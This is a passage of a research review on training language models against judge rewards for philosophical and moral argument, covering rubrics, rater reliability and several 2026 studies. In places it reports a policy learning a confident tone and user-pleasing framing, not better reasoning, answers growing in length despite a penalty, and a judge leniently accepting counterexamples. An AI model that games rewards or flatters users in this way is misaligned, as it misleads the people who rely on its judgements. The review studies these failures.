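The method assumes that expert writing is better than the model's, and its rubrics capture whatever separates the two. In papers, that turned out to be selection and focus. In philosophy, it might be the soundness of the arguments or the tone of a journal article. A rubric can also miss part of what experts do. The story-writing policy's sentences averaged 13 words before training and 27 after, compared with 17 for the human authors.

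### Uncommon arguments

Training can make a policy's answers more alike even without a reference answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) built a model that wrote database queries in five styles, then trained it with GRPO on verifiable rewards. Afterwards, most of its answers were in a single style. Much more of the variety survived when the penalty for drifting from the earlier model was changed to punish the loss of things that model could do. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training on a single score itself erodes diversity, with either GRPO or DPO.

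Some developers avoid references and judges by rewarding a policy for its own confidence. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this on writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, and the policy collapsed towards the most probable text, with less variety and less meaningful content. They report steady gains when they instead rewarded what a specialised policy adds to a general one.

The best evidence on arguments comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates and had five leading models answer the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced only about half of the human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1%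 of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators without giving them a reference answer. These included reward models trained on human preferences and a judge instructed to rate the quality of arguments. Across 102 debates, all six favoured essays whose main argument appeared in other essays over essays whose main argument was unique. For essays written by people, the evaluators favoured the shared argument in 59% to 75% of debates, and only the 59% result could easily be due to chance. The judge of argument quality did so in 62%.

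Common arguments may be better on average, and Kim and colleagues stress that they measured diversity, not quality. But a reward built on these evaluators would discourage rare arguments, good or bad. Human graders may not correct this. Boudreau and colleagues reported in 2016 that evaluators of medical research proposals gave lower scores to highly novel ones, so a judge trained to match people's ratings could do the same.

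None of these experiments used philosophical essays, so they can't show how large the penalty on new arguments would be in philosophy. It could be larger than in public debate, because a new philosophical argument often attacks something that most readers accept, or smaller, because philosophers know that a good counterexample is valuable.

### Changing what the rubric asks for

The table compares several remedies on the Gettier example, with a third essay added that argues that no list of conditions can define knowledge. The comparison assumes that the third essay meets the last two criteria of the original rubric, that both unorthodox essays argue well, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

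| Reward | Orthodox essay | Counterexample essay | Essay against definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Two opposed references, higher score counts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Extra criterion, weight 1.0: makes a good argument that the reference lacks | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| First criterion replaced: gives a reason that opponents would have to answer | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

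Adding a second reference protects the counterexample from being penalized, but not the next new idea. Somebody also has to write that reference, and before 1963 a developer might not have thought of one that made Gettier's point. Using several references is still useful for finding mistakes. *RubricCraft* (2026) had three families of models solve spreadsheet tasks and revised the rubric where their solutions differed. Models then reviewed 19 of the revisions made possible by using different families, and found that the original reference was wrong in 11. But the revised rubrics also accepted more wrong answers on those tasks, partly because the three families sometimes made the same mistake. Models that had all learned the orthodox definition of knowledge would also share its mistake.

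Extra credit for new arguments produces only a tie, because the first criterion still rewards the orthodox conclusion. An essay that found a new argument *for* the orthodox view would score highest. A larger bonus would put the counterexample ahead, but it would also increase the reward for strange arguments that the judge can't refute. Grading against several rated critiques doesn't avoid this problem, since the ratings help little in judging a point that none of the critiques makes.

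The replacement for the first criterion works best in the table. It specifies what a part of the essay must do and leaves the conclusion open, as the improved rubrics for paper sections did. Those rubrics don't depend entirely on their writer having seen the expert's text. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, expert sections outscored a model's by 1.79 when the rubric's writer hadn't seen the expert sections and by 2.49 when it had. With Muse Spark 1.1 as the judge, the gaps were 1.35 and 2.51.

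The drawback is that the judge must now decide whether an opponent would have to answer the reason given. That is harder than checking for a stated conclusion, and a judge that accepts familiar-sounding objections will often get it wrong. No fixed list of criteria avoids the problem completely. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any finite list, some true measure of quality is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. The proof doesn't show that anybody cares about this measure, so it is a reason to revise rubrics rather than abandon them.

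### Comparing essays without a reference

A pairwise judge doesn't need a reference, but its judgments still reflect what it learned about the subject in training. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) studies judges that first answer the question and then use that answer as the reference. The method works best when the judge is usually right. A judge that confidently gives a wrong answer will penalise correct ones. A judge that had learned the orthodox definition of knowledge might also penalise correct answers, even without writing down its own.

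Comparison does have an advantage in the Gettier case. The orthodox essay claims that justified true belief is always knowledge, and the counterexample essay describes a justified true belief that isn't. A judge that reads both can test the first essay's claim on Smith and his ten coins, which is much easier than coming up with the case itself. The advantage disappears if the two essays don't address the same claim.

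A developer could measure the penalty before training by giving a judge a reference and two essays of similar quality, one that supports the reference and one that refutes it with an argument experts accept. Gettier's argument would make a poor test, because current models' training data includes many discussions of it. Arguments published after the judge's training data ends would show more reliably whether it can recognise a good new argument.

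## Disagreement among expert graders

A developer needs experts to rate arguments, whether to train a judge on those ratings or to test it on new arguments. If experts rate the same argument very differently, the developer has to choose whose rating the policy should learn to satisfy. It is also hard to tell whether the judge or the expert is wrong when the judge disagrees with one of them.

### How closely LMCA's raters agreed

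Cooper and colleagues tested their raters' agreement on a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. At first, they did not see each other's ratings. They then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings, which took seven to eight hours in total, and also in writing.

The table shows how far people's and GPT-5's ratings were from the group's average rating after the discussion. The measure is the custom weighted loss, a weighted average of the gaps between ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

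| Ratings | Critiques that everyone rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People, before discussion | 0.064–0.149 | 0.081–0.127 |
| People, after discussion | 0.044–0.065 | 0.058–0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

Before the discussion, the rater furthest from the average was almost as far from it as GPT-5 was on the critiques that everyone rated. The margins of error on these first ratings are wide, up to 0.073. After the discussion, every rater was much closer to the average than GPT-5 was.

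The comparison slightly understates the human raters' distance from the average because each person's own final rating is included in it. With six raters, a person's distance from the average of the other five is about a fifth larger than the distance from the average of all six, so 0.065 becomes roughly 0.08. That is still about half of GPT-5's distance.

Raters agreed more on how critiques ranked than on how good they were. On the ranking measure, their first ratings had errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. Cooper and colleagues advise caution because GPT-5's margin of error is as large as the 0.068 error. If the pattern holds, it would help reinforcement learning, which depends on comparisons within a group.

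Graders disagree more in larger samples rated without discussion. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Emery Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's. These losses are larger partly because one person's first ratings include mistakes. GPT-5 is from 2025, and newer models rate LMCA's critiques more accurately.

Emery Cooper also rechecked nearly all her ratings of the 52 critiques before she saw anyone else's. This reduced the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' assessments, but felt that looking again helped much more. Some of the disagreement therefore came from slips that a rater could correct alone, which takes much less effort than a meeting of six people.

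### What the raters disagreed about

Large disagreements most often arose because raters had understood a position or a critique differently. One position was a blog post that Oesterheld himself had written, and the raters still debated which of its claims was the main conclusion. This affected their ratings because a critique gets a low centrality rating if it attacks only a side claim. Raters also differed on how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation.

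Models sometimes make a good point in a critique, apparently by accident, and then add an example that shows they have not understood it. Raters also disagreed about how much credit to give for the good point. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing positions that call for detailed critiques, because a reader can easily find a simple point in a vague text but is unlikely to find a sophisticated one there.

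After discussion, most of the large disagreements shrank to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters, but three stayed large. In one of those three, the raters kept finding each other's interpretations implausible.

Another was about freedom. The position is that a poor person is as free as a rich one and only lacks the means to use that freedom, because only active interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, as it does to randomly chosen babies. Neither can walk, and neither could have prevented it. The critic argues that it seems odd to call only one of them free to walk, so freedom must depend on a person's situation and not on how it came about.

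A rater who shares this intuition will think the critique does serious damage. A rater who doesn't can reply that people in the same situation often differ because of their history. For example, someone who drops a wallet and someone whose wallet is stolen have both lost their wallets, but only the second is the victim of a crime.

The last dispute concerned the position that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and paying them fair compensation. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it even for equality. Raters disagreed about how far the position had already allowed for this objection. Someone who proposes compulsory moves presumably knows that they override people's choices, but the position gives no reason why equality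 should matter more than choice, and a critic can fairly point that out.

All four raters gave both critiques a centrality of 1.00, so the whole dispute was about how well the critiques succeed.

| Rater | Freedom: strength | Freedom: overall | Housing: strength | Housing: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Alexander Kastner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
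| Chi Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Oesterheld was the most generous rater of the freedom critique and the strictest rater of the housing critique. Adjusting for strict and lenient raters therefore wouldn't remove the disagreement. The freedom critique's average overall rating of 0.63 doesn't show that three raters thought it was good and one thought it was fairly weak.

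For training, disputes about interpretation are less serious than disputes about intuitions, because a policy can learn to write more clearly and a developer can add background to a position. But readers with different intuitions about freedom would still disagree about a perfectly clear argument concerning the person born without legs.

### Marks for philosophy essays

University teachers also mark whole essays, usually without a detailed shared rubric. For *Judgment calls*, in the magazine *Times Higher Education*, Attwood (2008) sent one first-year essay on Descartes' arguments for the distinction between mind and body to ten philosophy academics in the United Kingdom. Nine gave it 0, 53, 56, 58, 60, 60, 60, 63 and 66 out of 100. The tenth gave it 17 out of 20 and called it a good upper second, a British grade that usually corresponds to 60–69 out of 100.

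Without the zero and the mark out of 20, the average is 59.5, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Several markers found this reassuring. One said the comments revealed a robust consensus about the essay's strengths and weaknesses, and many did complain about the same underdeveloped criticisms of Descartes. But markers sometimes gave similar marks for opposite reasons. The marker who gave 63 found the descriptions of Descartes' arguments clear and sensible, while one who gave 60 thought the student often failed to report Descartes' claims accurately. Training a judge model only on the marks would leave out this disagreement.

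The zero came from the only marker who noticed that the student had paraphrased long passages of a well-known textbook. George MacDonald Ross, a philosopher at Leeds, called it "an astute bit of marking". When the others saw the evidence, one agreed with the zero and another thought it too harsh for a first-year student. A developer who discarded extreme ratings as noise would discard this one first, and could also discard the rating of someone who alone spotted an invalid step in an argument.

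The experiment involved one essay, and the markers didn't know what the student's course had covered. *A case of considered judgment*, an editorial in Times Higher Education, calls the results a snapshot and doesn't claim they are scientific. Other evidence about philosophy marking is also thin. The Office du Baccalauréat's *Canevas pour l'évaluation des épreuves de philosophie du baccalauréat 2016* (2026), a guide for markers of Senegal's school-leaving exams, describes the gaps between markers as sometimes glaring but gives no figures.

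Even a precise spread of marks on one essay would not show how reliable the marking is, because that also depends on how much essays differ from one another. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the texts rather than from the raters:

reliability = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of raters' errors)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 4 points between markers gives a variance of 16. If essay quality on a course has a standard deviation of 8 points, the reliability is 64 ÷ (64 + 16), or 0.80. If the essays are more alike, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same markers have a reliability of 0.50. "Quality" here means the average mark that a very large number of similar markers would give, which may not be what the essay deserves.

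### Referees and grant reviewers

Researchers have measured reliability much more thoroughly for journal referees, who advise editors on which papers to publish. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single referee was 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower reliability, so the lower figure may be more accurate. The paper compared economics and law, the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences, so its results may not carry over to philosophy.

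Agreement among grant reviewers is similarly low. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of earlier research, cites a study that found 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for the sciences, though some other studies found much higher agreement.

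It is unclear whether reviewers agree less in the humanities than in other subjects. In the Norwegian data, reviewers' scores differed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap between the two was only 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences at the Austrian Science Fund. Both results could be right if humanities reviewers differ more about each proposal but the proposals also differ more in quality, which raises reliability.

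The philosopher Brad Wray argues that low agreement between referees is not a reason to condemn peer review, according to Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*. An editor may want referees who notice different things. Those differences are less useful when a judge turns its verdict into one number.

### Why a perfect judge scores 85

Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose that a person's rating equals the text's quality plus an independent error. A perfect judge reports the quality exactly, but its ratings still can't match the person's, because the person's contain errors. The correlation between them is

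standard deviation of quality ÷ standard deviation of the person's ratings = √reliability

For the essays with a reliability of 0.80, a judge that never makes a mistake would correlate with a typical marker at √0.80, or about 0.89, and so would seem imperfect.

Cooper and colleagues estimate from their raters' agreement that the ceiling for LMCA is about 85, meaning a correlation of 0.85. Squaring this correlation gives an implied reliability of about 0.72. Most of the critiques have only one rating, so that reliability is close to that of a single rater.

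Averaging several raters helps because their independent errors partly cancel. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × reliability of one ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one)

For four raters as reliable as LMCA's, that is 2.89 ÷ 3.17, or about 0.91. The table uses both formulas to calculate the highest correlation a perfect judge could reach with the average of several raters.

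| Raters averaged | Reliability of one rater: 0.72 (implied for LMCA) | 0.34 (journal referees) | 0.21 (grants, humanities and social sciences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

By the same formulas, one LMCA rater is about as informative as five journal referees. This is probably because LMCA's raters share a long rubric, the texts are short, and many of the critiques are so bad that raters easily agree about them, whereas referees mostly compare competent papers. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders they studied would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good.

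Schools and universities can rarely pay for so many readers. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) explore cheaper ways to use several markers in England, where one person usually marks each exam essay. Markers might compare essays in pairs, rank them, or assign them only to broad levels.

### Whether the ceiling limits a reward

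The ceiling of 85 limits a judge's test score, but a judge can be more accurate than the experts whose ratings it learned from. If Emery Cooper rates one critique too high because she is tired and another too low because she misreads a sentence, a judge trained on hundreds of her ratings has no consistent pattern of mistakes to copy. A developer who trains a judge on a bell curve around each expert's rating, as in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, could also widen the curve for critiques that raters disagreed on.

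A rater's stable opinions are different, because a judge can learn them. Hesselberg and colleagues use a distinction between three kinds of noise, which affect a reward in different ways:

- *Level noise* is one rater's general strictness or leniency. GRPO cancels it out.
- *Occasion noise* is the variation in one person's ratings of the same text on different days. It mostly cancels out over a large training set.
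- *Pattern noise* is a rater's particular reaction to a certain kind of text. It remains, and the judge passes it on to the policy.

Emery Cooper's doubts about the freedom critique might be pattern noise. If she reacts the same way to similar critiques, a judge trained on her ratings will learn to mark down arguments that rely on such cases, and a policy trained against that judge will stop writing them. If the judge exceeded the ceiling, for example by scoring 95 against her ratings, it would probably have learned her personal views as well as what makes an argument good.

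Reliability also falls when a policy's texts are similar in quality. Suppose the quality of LMCA's critiques has a standard deviation of 0.32 and a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives the implied reliability of 0.72. If a policy then writes 16 critiques of one position and their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.10, the rater's reliability on that group is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.20. Averaging four raters would raise it to 0.50. The same figures apply to a judge model whose errors are as large and as independent as a rater's.

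Disagreement probably gets worse as the policy improves. Cooper and colleagues found strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to determine than ratings near 0 or 1, and sometimes found no concrete reason for differences of up to 0.3 in that range. An untrained policy writes many worthless critiques that raters can confidently reject. As it improves, more of its critiques fall in the middle range, where raters can still tell whether the average is rising but often can't tell which of two critiques is better.

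### When raters share a bias

Averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share. If every rater scores vivid stories 0.1 too high, the average of a thousand raters will also be 0.1 too high. Reliability can't be used to detect this error because it measures how consistently raters agree, including when they share the same bias.

Suppose differences in argument quality contribute a variance of 0.05 to every rater's scores, a shared taste for vivid stories, unrelated to quality, contributes another 0.05, and each rater's own errors add 0.04. Two raters' scores would then correlate at 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or 0.71, almost the same as the reliability implied by LMCA's ceiling.

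| Judge | Correlation with one rater | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judges only quality | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Judges quality and shares the raters' taste | 0.85 | 0.71 |

On a test like LMCA, the worse judge would score 25 points higher. No evidence shows that LMCA's raters share a taste this strong, but agreement between them couldn't rule it out.

LMCA's raters are also a small group, several of whom worked together to design the dataset and wrote the rubric. A wider selection of philosophers would probably agree less. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. In their data, reviewers of the same gender agreed slightly more. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than average, although the researchers had expected them to disagree less.

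Philosophers have accused their own journals of narrowness. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (Katzav and Vaesen, 2017) examines how peer review affected the record of philosophy when editorial policy changed at the leading journal *Mind* in the twentieth century. *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, uses *Mind*'s history to argue that peer review has favoured some philosophical approaches over others. It recommends that journals relax their standards and let a wider range of people decide what enters the debate. A panel of raters drawn from one approach could agree closely with one another while giving low marks to most work from other approaches.

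The LMCA raters may also have ended up agreeing out of politeness or fatigue, since they talked for seven hours. But they were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed, and Emery Cooper's ratings had already moved towards the final average when she rechecked them alone. The discussion could still have spread one persuasive person's mistake to everyone.

In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) goes further and argues that agreement among philosophers on an answer gives no reason to think it true. She draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. A standard result in that field shows why independence matters. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything, but their majority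 is right only 60% of the time.

Smith's conclusion is about answers to philosophical questions, whereas LMCA's raters judge arguments, so some of the raters' agreement is more trustworthy. They probably agreed about the weak Aunt Dahlia critique because they could all see the same flaw. The rating of the freedom critique depends much more on a shared intuition. Even if four raters had all found that critique convincing, a developer would have had little more reason to trust it.

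A developer could measure how much of the agreement is specific to one group by recruiting a second panel from a different philosophical tradition. Both panels would score the same 52 critiques with the same rubric and discuss them separately, and the developer would compare their average scores. Each rater would spend about 12 to 21 hours, with 5 to 15 minutes on each critique and eight hours of discussion. If the two averages differed by much more than the raters within each panel did, the developer would have to choose which panel's standard to train the policy on, or train a separate judge for each.

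## Models trained or tested on philosophical and moral argument

Developers have mostly used judge rewards to train models on medicine, science and stories. A few studies test models on philosophical or moral argument. One, from October 2026, rewarded a model for winning comparisons between its own moral arguments. The model became more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve, and no person rated its arguments.

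### Ranking short arguments

A judge's verdicts can improve a policy's arguments only if the judge usually prefers the better argument. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on 1,271 short arguments about 20 debate topics. Crowd-workers had compared nearly 14,000 pairs of these arguments on logic, on rhetoric (whether the argument would persuade its audience) and on dialectic (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement). The models made the same comparisons, answering A, B or tie, and the study used the Bradley–Terry model to turn both sets of verdicts into rankings. Llama-70B came closest to the crowd-workers when its prompt included three examples for each topic.

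| Method | Same verdict as the crowd-worker | Correlation with the crowd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35.8% | −0.02 |
| Always answering A | 46.9% | 0.10 |
| Llama-70B with examples | 52.9% | 0.47 |

Llama-70B agreed with the crowd-workers only six percentage points more often than a program that always answers A. Its chance-corrected score was 0.493, which Ocampo and colleagues call moderate agreement, but random guessing scored 0.286 on the same measure when it should score about 0. The correlation between a model's rankings and the crowd's is a better measure of agreement, because two of the other models, which tended to pick argument B, matched the crowd-workers on 39% to 45% of pairs even though their rankings had almost no correlation with the crowd's.

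Only one crowd-worker compared each pair on each dimension, so the crowd's errors limit the correlation by an unknown amount. The rankings from Llama-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, much higher than either had with the crowd's. Crowd errors probably explain part of this gap, but the two models may also share preferences that people lack, which would make either one a poor gold judge for a policy trained against the other.

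Llama-70B's correlation with the crowd-workers was almost the same for logic (0.474), rhetoric (0.476) and dialectic (0.469). Ocampo and colleagues take this to mean that no dimension was harder to judge than the others. The same pattern would also appear if the model and the crowd-workers each scored all three dimensions from one general impression of the argument. In that case, rewarding a model for its logic score would partly reward persuasiveness.

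### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers test definitions by looking for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, and Socrates asks whether it would be just to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models use this method on 20 concepts, including friend, game and lying. One copy of a model finds a counterexample to a simple definition, another copy repairs the definition, and the process repeats. The models received no training for this.

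One starting definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. A model gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so the counterexample works, and all the raters accepted it. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five human raters rejected it because they did not think make-believe without rules is a game. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge model, accepted it and cited the opinion of psychologists and game theorists, but under LMCA's rules such appeals add nothing to a critique's strength.

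The philosopher Drucker, the linguist Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students each rated the same 60 counterexamples, all written by Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Readers can work out the full comparison for the 300 human verdicts from the number of disagreements in each direction.

| | Person accepted | Person rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
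| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |

A person agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. A reward based on its verdicts would help at first by discouraging counterexamples that people usually reject. But once Opus accepted everything the policy wrote, the reward would stop distinguishing good counterexamples from bad ones, and people might still reject about half of them. A finer scale might help, because Opus's 1-to-5 ratings of each counterexample's importance had a correlation of 0.59 with people's.

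Overall agreement would not reveal this problem. Opus matched the majority of the human raters on 68% of the counterexamples, which is within the 57% to 78% range for agreement between pairs of people. Its errors were unusual only in that they tended to be lenient. This may be because Opus was judging its own work, but the study did not test that.

Playing more rounds did not produce better definitions. In the longest runs, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stayed about the same, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Opus accepted 48% of the counterexamples at the start and 9% at the end. The aim of the game is a definition with no valid counterexamples, but these definitions had mostly become lists of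 exceptions. Letting the models see all the earlier rounds made no difference.

Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game for comparison, and they point out that philosophers have improved some definitions over much longer periods. The result still matters to developers who use critiques as feedback, because a false objection from the critic leads the writer to change something that wasn't wrong, and the text gets longer.

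### A model that judges its own moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding it for arguing well. They had the language model Gemma-4 31B extract 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and translate each into logical statements. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either of the dilemma's two duties but not both. For example, a man who can feed a starving child only by stealing bread must break either his duty to help or his duty to obey the law.

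The program accepted 156 dilemmas. The researchers paired each one with each of five ethical theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. This made 780 prompts. For each, the model must give a clear recommendation and argue for it strictly within the named theory. Training has four steps for each prompt.

1. The policy, the smaller Gemma-4 4B, writes eight answers, each after some private reasoning.
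2. The same model compares every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 56 comparisons. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. The software turns the comparisons into a strength for each answer and subtracts a penalty from answers that are longer than the group's average.
4. The training algorithm makes the stronger answers more probable. It applies the reward only to the visible answers, not to the private reasoning.

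The judge and the policy are the same model, so the judge also changes at every training step. The judge's instructions list 15 dimensions of quality from an established classification.

| Aspect | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency, believable premises, relevant premises, sufficient premises |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness, credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate tone, arrangement |
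| Dialectic | Reasonableness, arguments and framing the audience would accept, relevance to the issue, answers to likely objections |
| Overall | Overall quality |

The judge considers all 15 dimensions and then gives a verdict on each of the four aspects, but only the overall verdict affects the reward. Six of the dimensions concern rhetoric, including emotional appeal, so the reward is not designed to separate the quality of the reasons from the persuasiveness of the text.

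Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores leave no room for ties, so the software uses a variant:

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + ν × strength of B)

The number ν is greater than 1. If it were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%.

The researchers first checked the judge on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that crowd-workers had rated. On about two thirds of the pairs, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, and 78.5% of those verdicts matched the crowd's. The 31-billion-parameter model was about as accurate, at 80.4%, but left only 10.7% of pairs undecided. This is good evidence that the small judge agrees with the crowd when its verdict doesn't depend on the order, but weaker evidence that it recognises sound reasoning, since IBM's crowd-workers were giving a general impression of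 short debating points.

### What the reward taught

Training ran through the prompts twice, and the researchers compared the policy's answers from the two passes on 101 features of style. The later answers sounded more like rulings, with shorter sentences, many more uses of *must* and *should*, and fewer of *because*, *though* and *even if*. In a first-pass essay on capital punishment, the policy wrote that a person has worth "because it is a rational agent", while in a second-pass essay on the same dilemma it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

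The judge rewarded *must* and *should* more strongly than any other stylistic feature. These words became more common under all five theories, while Kantian vocabulary became less common in answers to Kantian prompts, so the policy had learned a tone rather than a moral doctrine. Words such as *may* and *might* also became more common, which the researchers take as a sign that the policy was not becoming dogmatic. But *may* on its own does not show what the writer is conceding, as a qualification introduced by *though* or *even if* usually does.

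Answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078, despite the length penalty. The penalty compares an answer only with the others in its group. If all eight answers grow from 800 words to 1,000, none of them is penalized for it.

Three tests measured the policy's moral judgement without relying on a judge. MoralChoice presents dilemmas with two options, and the researchers checked whether the policy's verdict changed when they swapped the order. ELEPHANT contains posts from people seeking advice, and one of its tests presents the same conflict from each side to see whether the policy supports whoever is telling the story. In MORABLES, the policy chooses the moral of a fable from five options.

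ELEPHANT also measures whether a reply is indirect and whether it accepts the user's framing. If someone asks how to make her brother apologise, a reply that accepts her framing assumes that he owes her an apology. A judge has to decide whether a reply does this. Each model first judged its own replies, and then Gemma-4 31B, which had not changed during training, judged the same replies.

| Measure | Judge | Before training | After training |
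|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options (ambiguous dilemmas) | None | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Supports whoever tells the story | None | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | None | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Gives indirect advice | The model itself | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Gives indirect advice | Gemma-4 31B | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing | The model itself | 5.2% | 7.5% |
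| Accepts the user's framing | Gemma-4 31B | 54.3% | 58.6% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the result decisive but pliable. The policy gave firmer verdicts and changed them less often when the order changed, but it was slightly more likely to accept the user's version of events and slightly worse at fables. Its tendency to support the narrator hardly changed.

The outside judge flagged ten times as many of the untrained model's replies for accepting the user's framing as the model did when judging itself. These included nearly all the replies the model had flagged, so the judges differed mainly in how readily they objected. Nobody compared either judge with human readers, and the outside judge belongs to the same family of models, so the researchers trust only the direction of change, which was the same for both. By the model's own judgement, about 95% of the replies were free of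 the problem, but if the outside judge, a larger model, is closer to the truth, fewer than half were.

### Why a firmer verdict was not a better one

The researchers suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premise in the prompt because it is the easiest one available. The training data may have encouraged this. Every dilemma had passed a check that ruled out compromise, and every prompt supplied the facts and the theory to apply, so the policy had no reason to ask whether the description was fair or whether a third option existed. People asking for advice often leave out both. The judge's instructions may also have contributed, since the judge scores whether the audience would accept the argument's framing. The researchers tested neither explanation.

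Consistency was easy to produce without training in argument. With four random examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict only 4.3% of the time when the order of the options changed, less often than the trained policy. Four carefully chosen examples lowered that rate to 2.1% and also made the model support the narrator less often, 26.8% of the time. But with those examples the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies by its own count, far more often than the trained policy.

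The researchers did two more training runs to test whether the design caused the problem. One used dilemmas invented by a model instead of dilemmas from novels, and the other applied the reward to the private reasoning as well. Both kept the gain in consistency and supported the narrator more often than the main version did, by 4.6 and 3.7 points. The researchers ran each version only once.

Training also made the model a less consistent judge of arguments. It left 47.3% of the crowd-workers' pairs undecided, up from 33.5% before training, mostly because its choice depended on which argument came first. Its moral verdicts, in contrast, depended less on order after training. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, its accuracy stayed the same.

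These results don't show whether the arguments improved, because the tests measure a model's conclusions, and a model could argue better without reaching better conclusions. The judge's separate verdicts give only a hint. On the policy's own answers, the judge's overall verdict followed its verdict on dialectic most closely and its verdict on rhetoric least, although on the crowd-workers' arguments it had matched the verdict on rhetoric most often. That could mean the judge paid more attention to reasons than the researchers had feared. But the judge decided what counted as good dialectic, so people would have to rate the answers to find out.

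### Other ways of training on argument

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a policy trained against a judge that learned from experts' ratings of conceptual arguments, such as the judge fine-tuned on LMCA. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses LMCA only to test how well its models rate arguments. It warns that its scores are not comparable with the published ones because the original prompt is not public. Only the difference between a model's scores before and after training is therefore informative.

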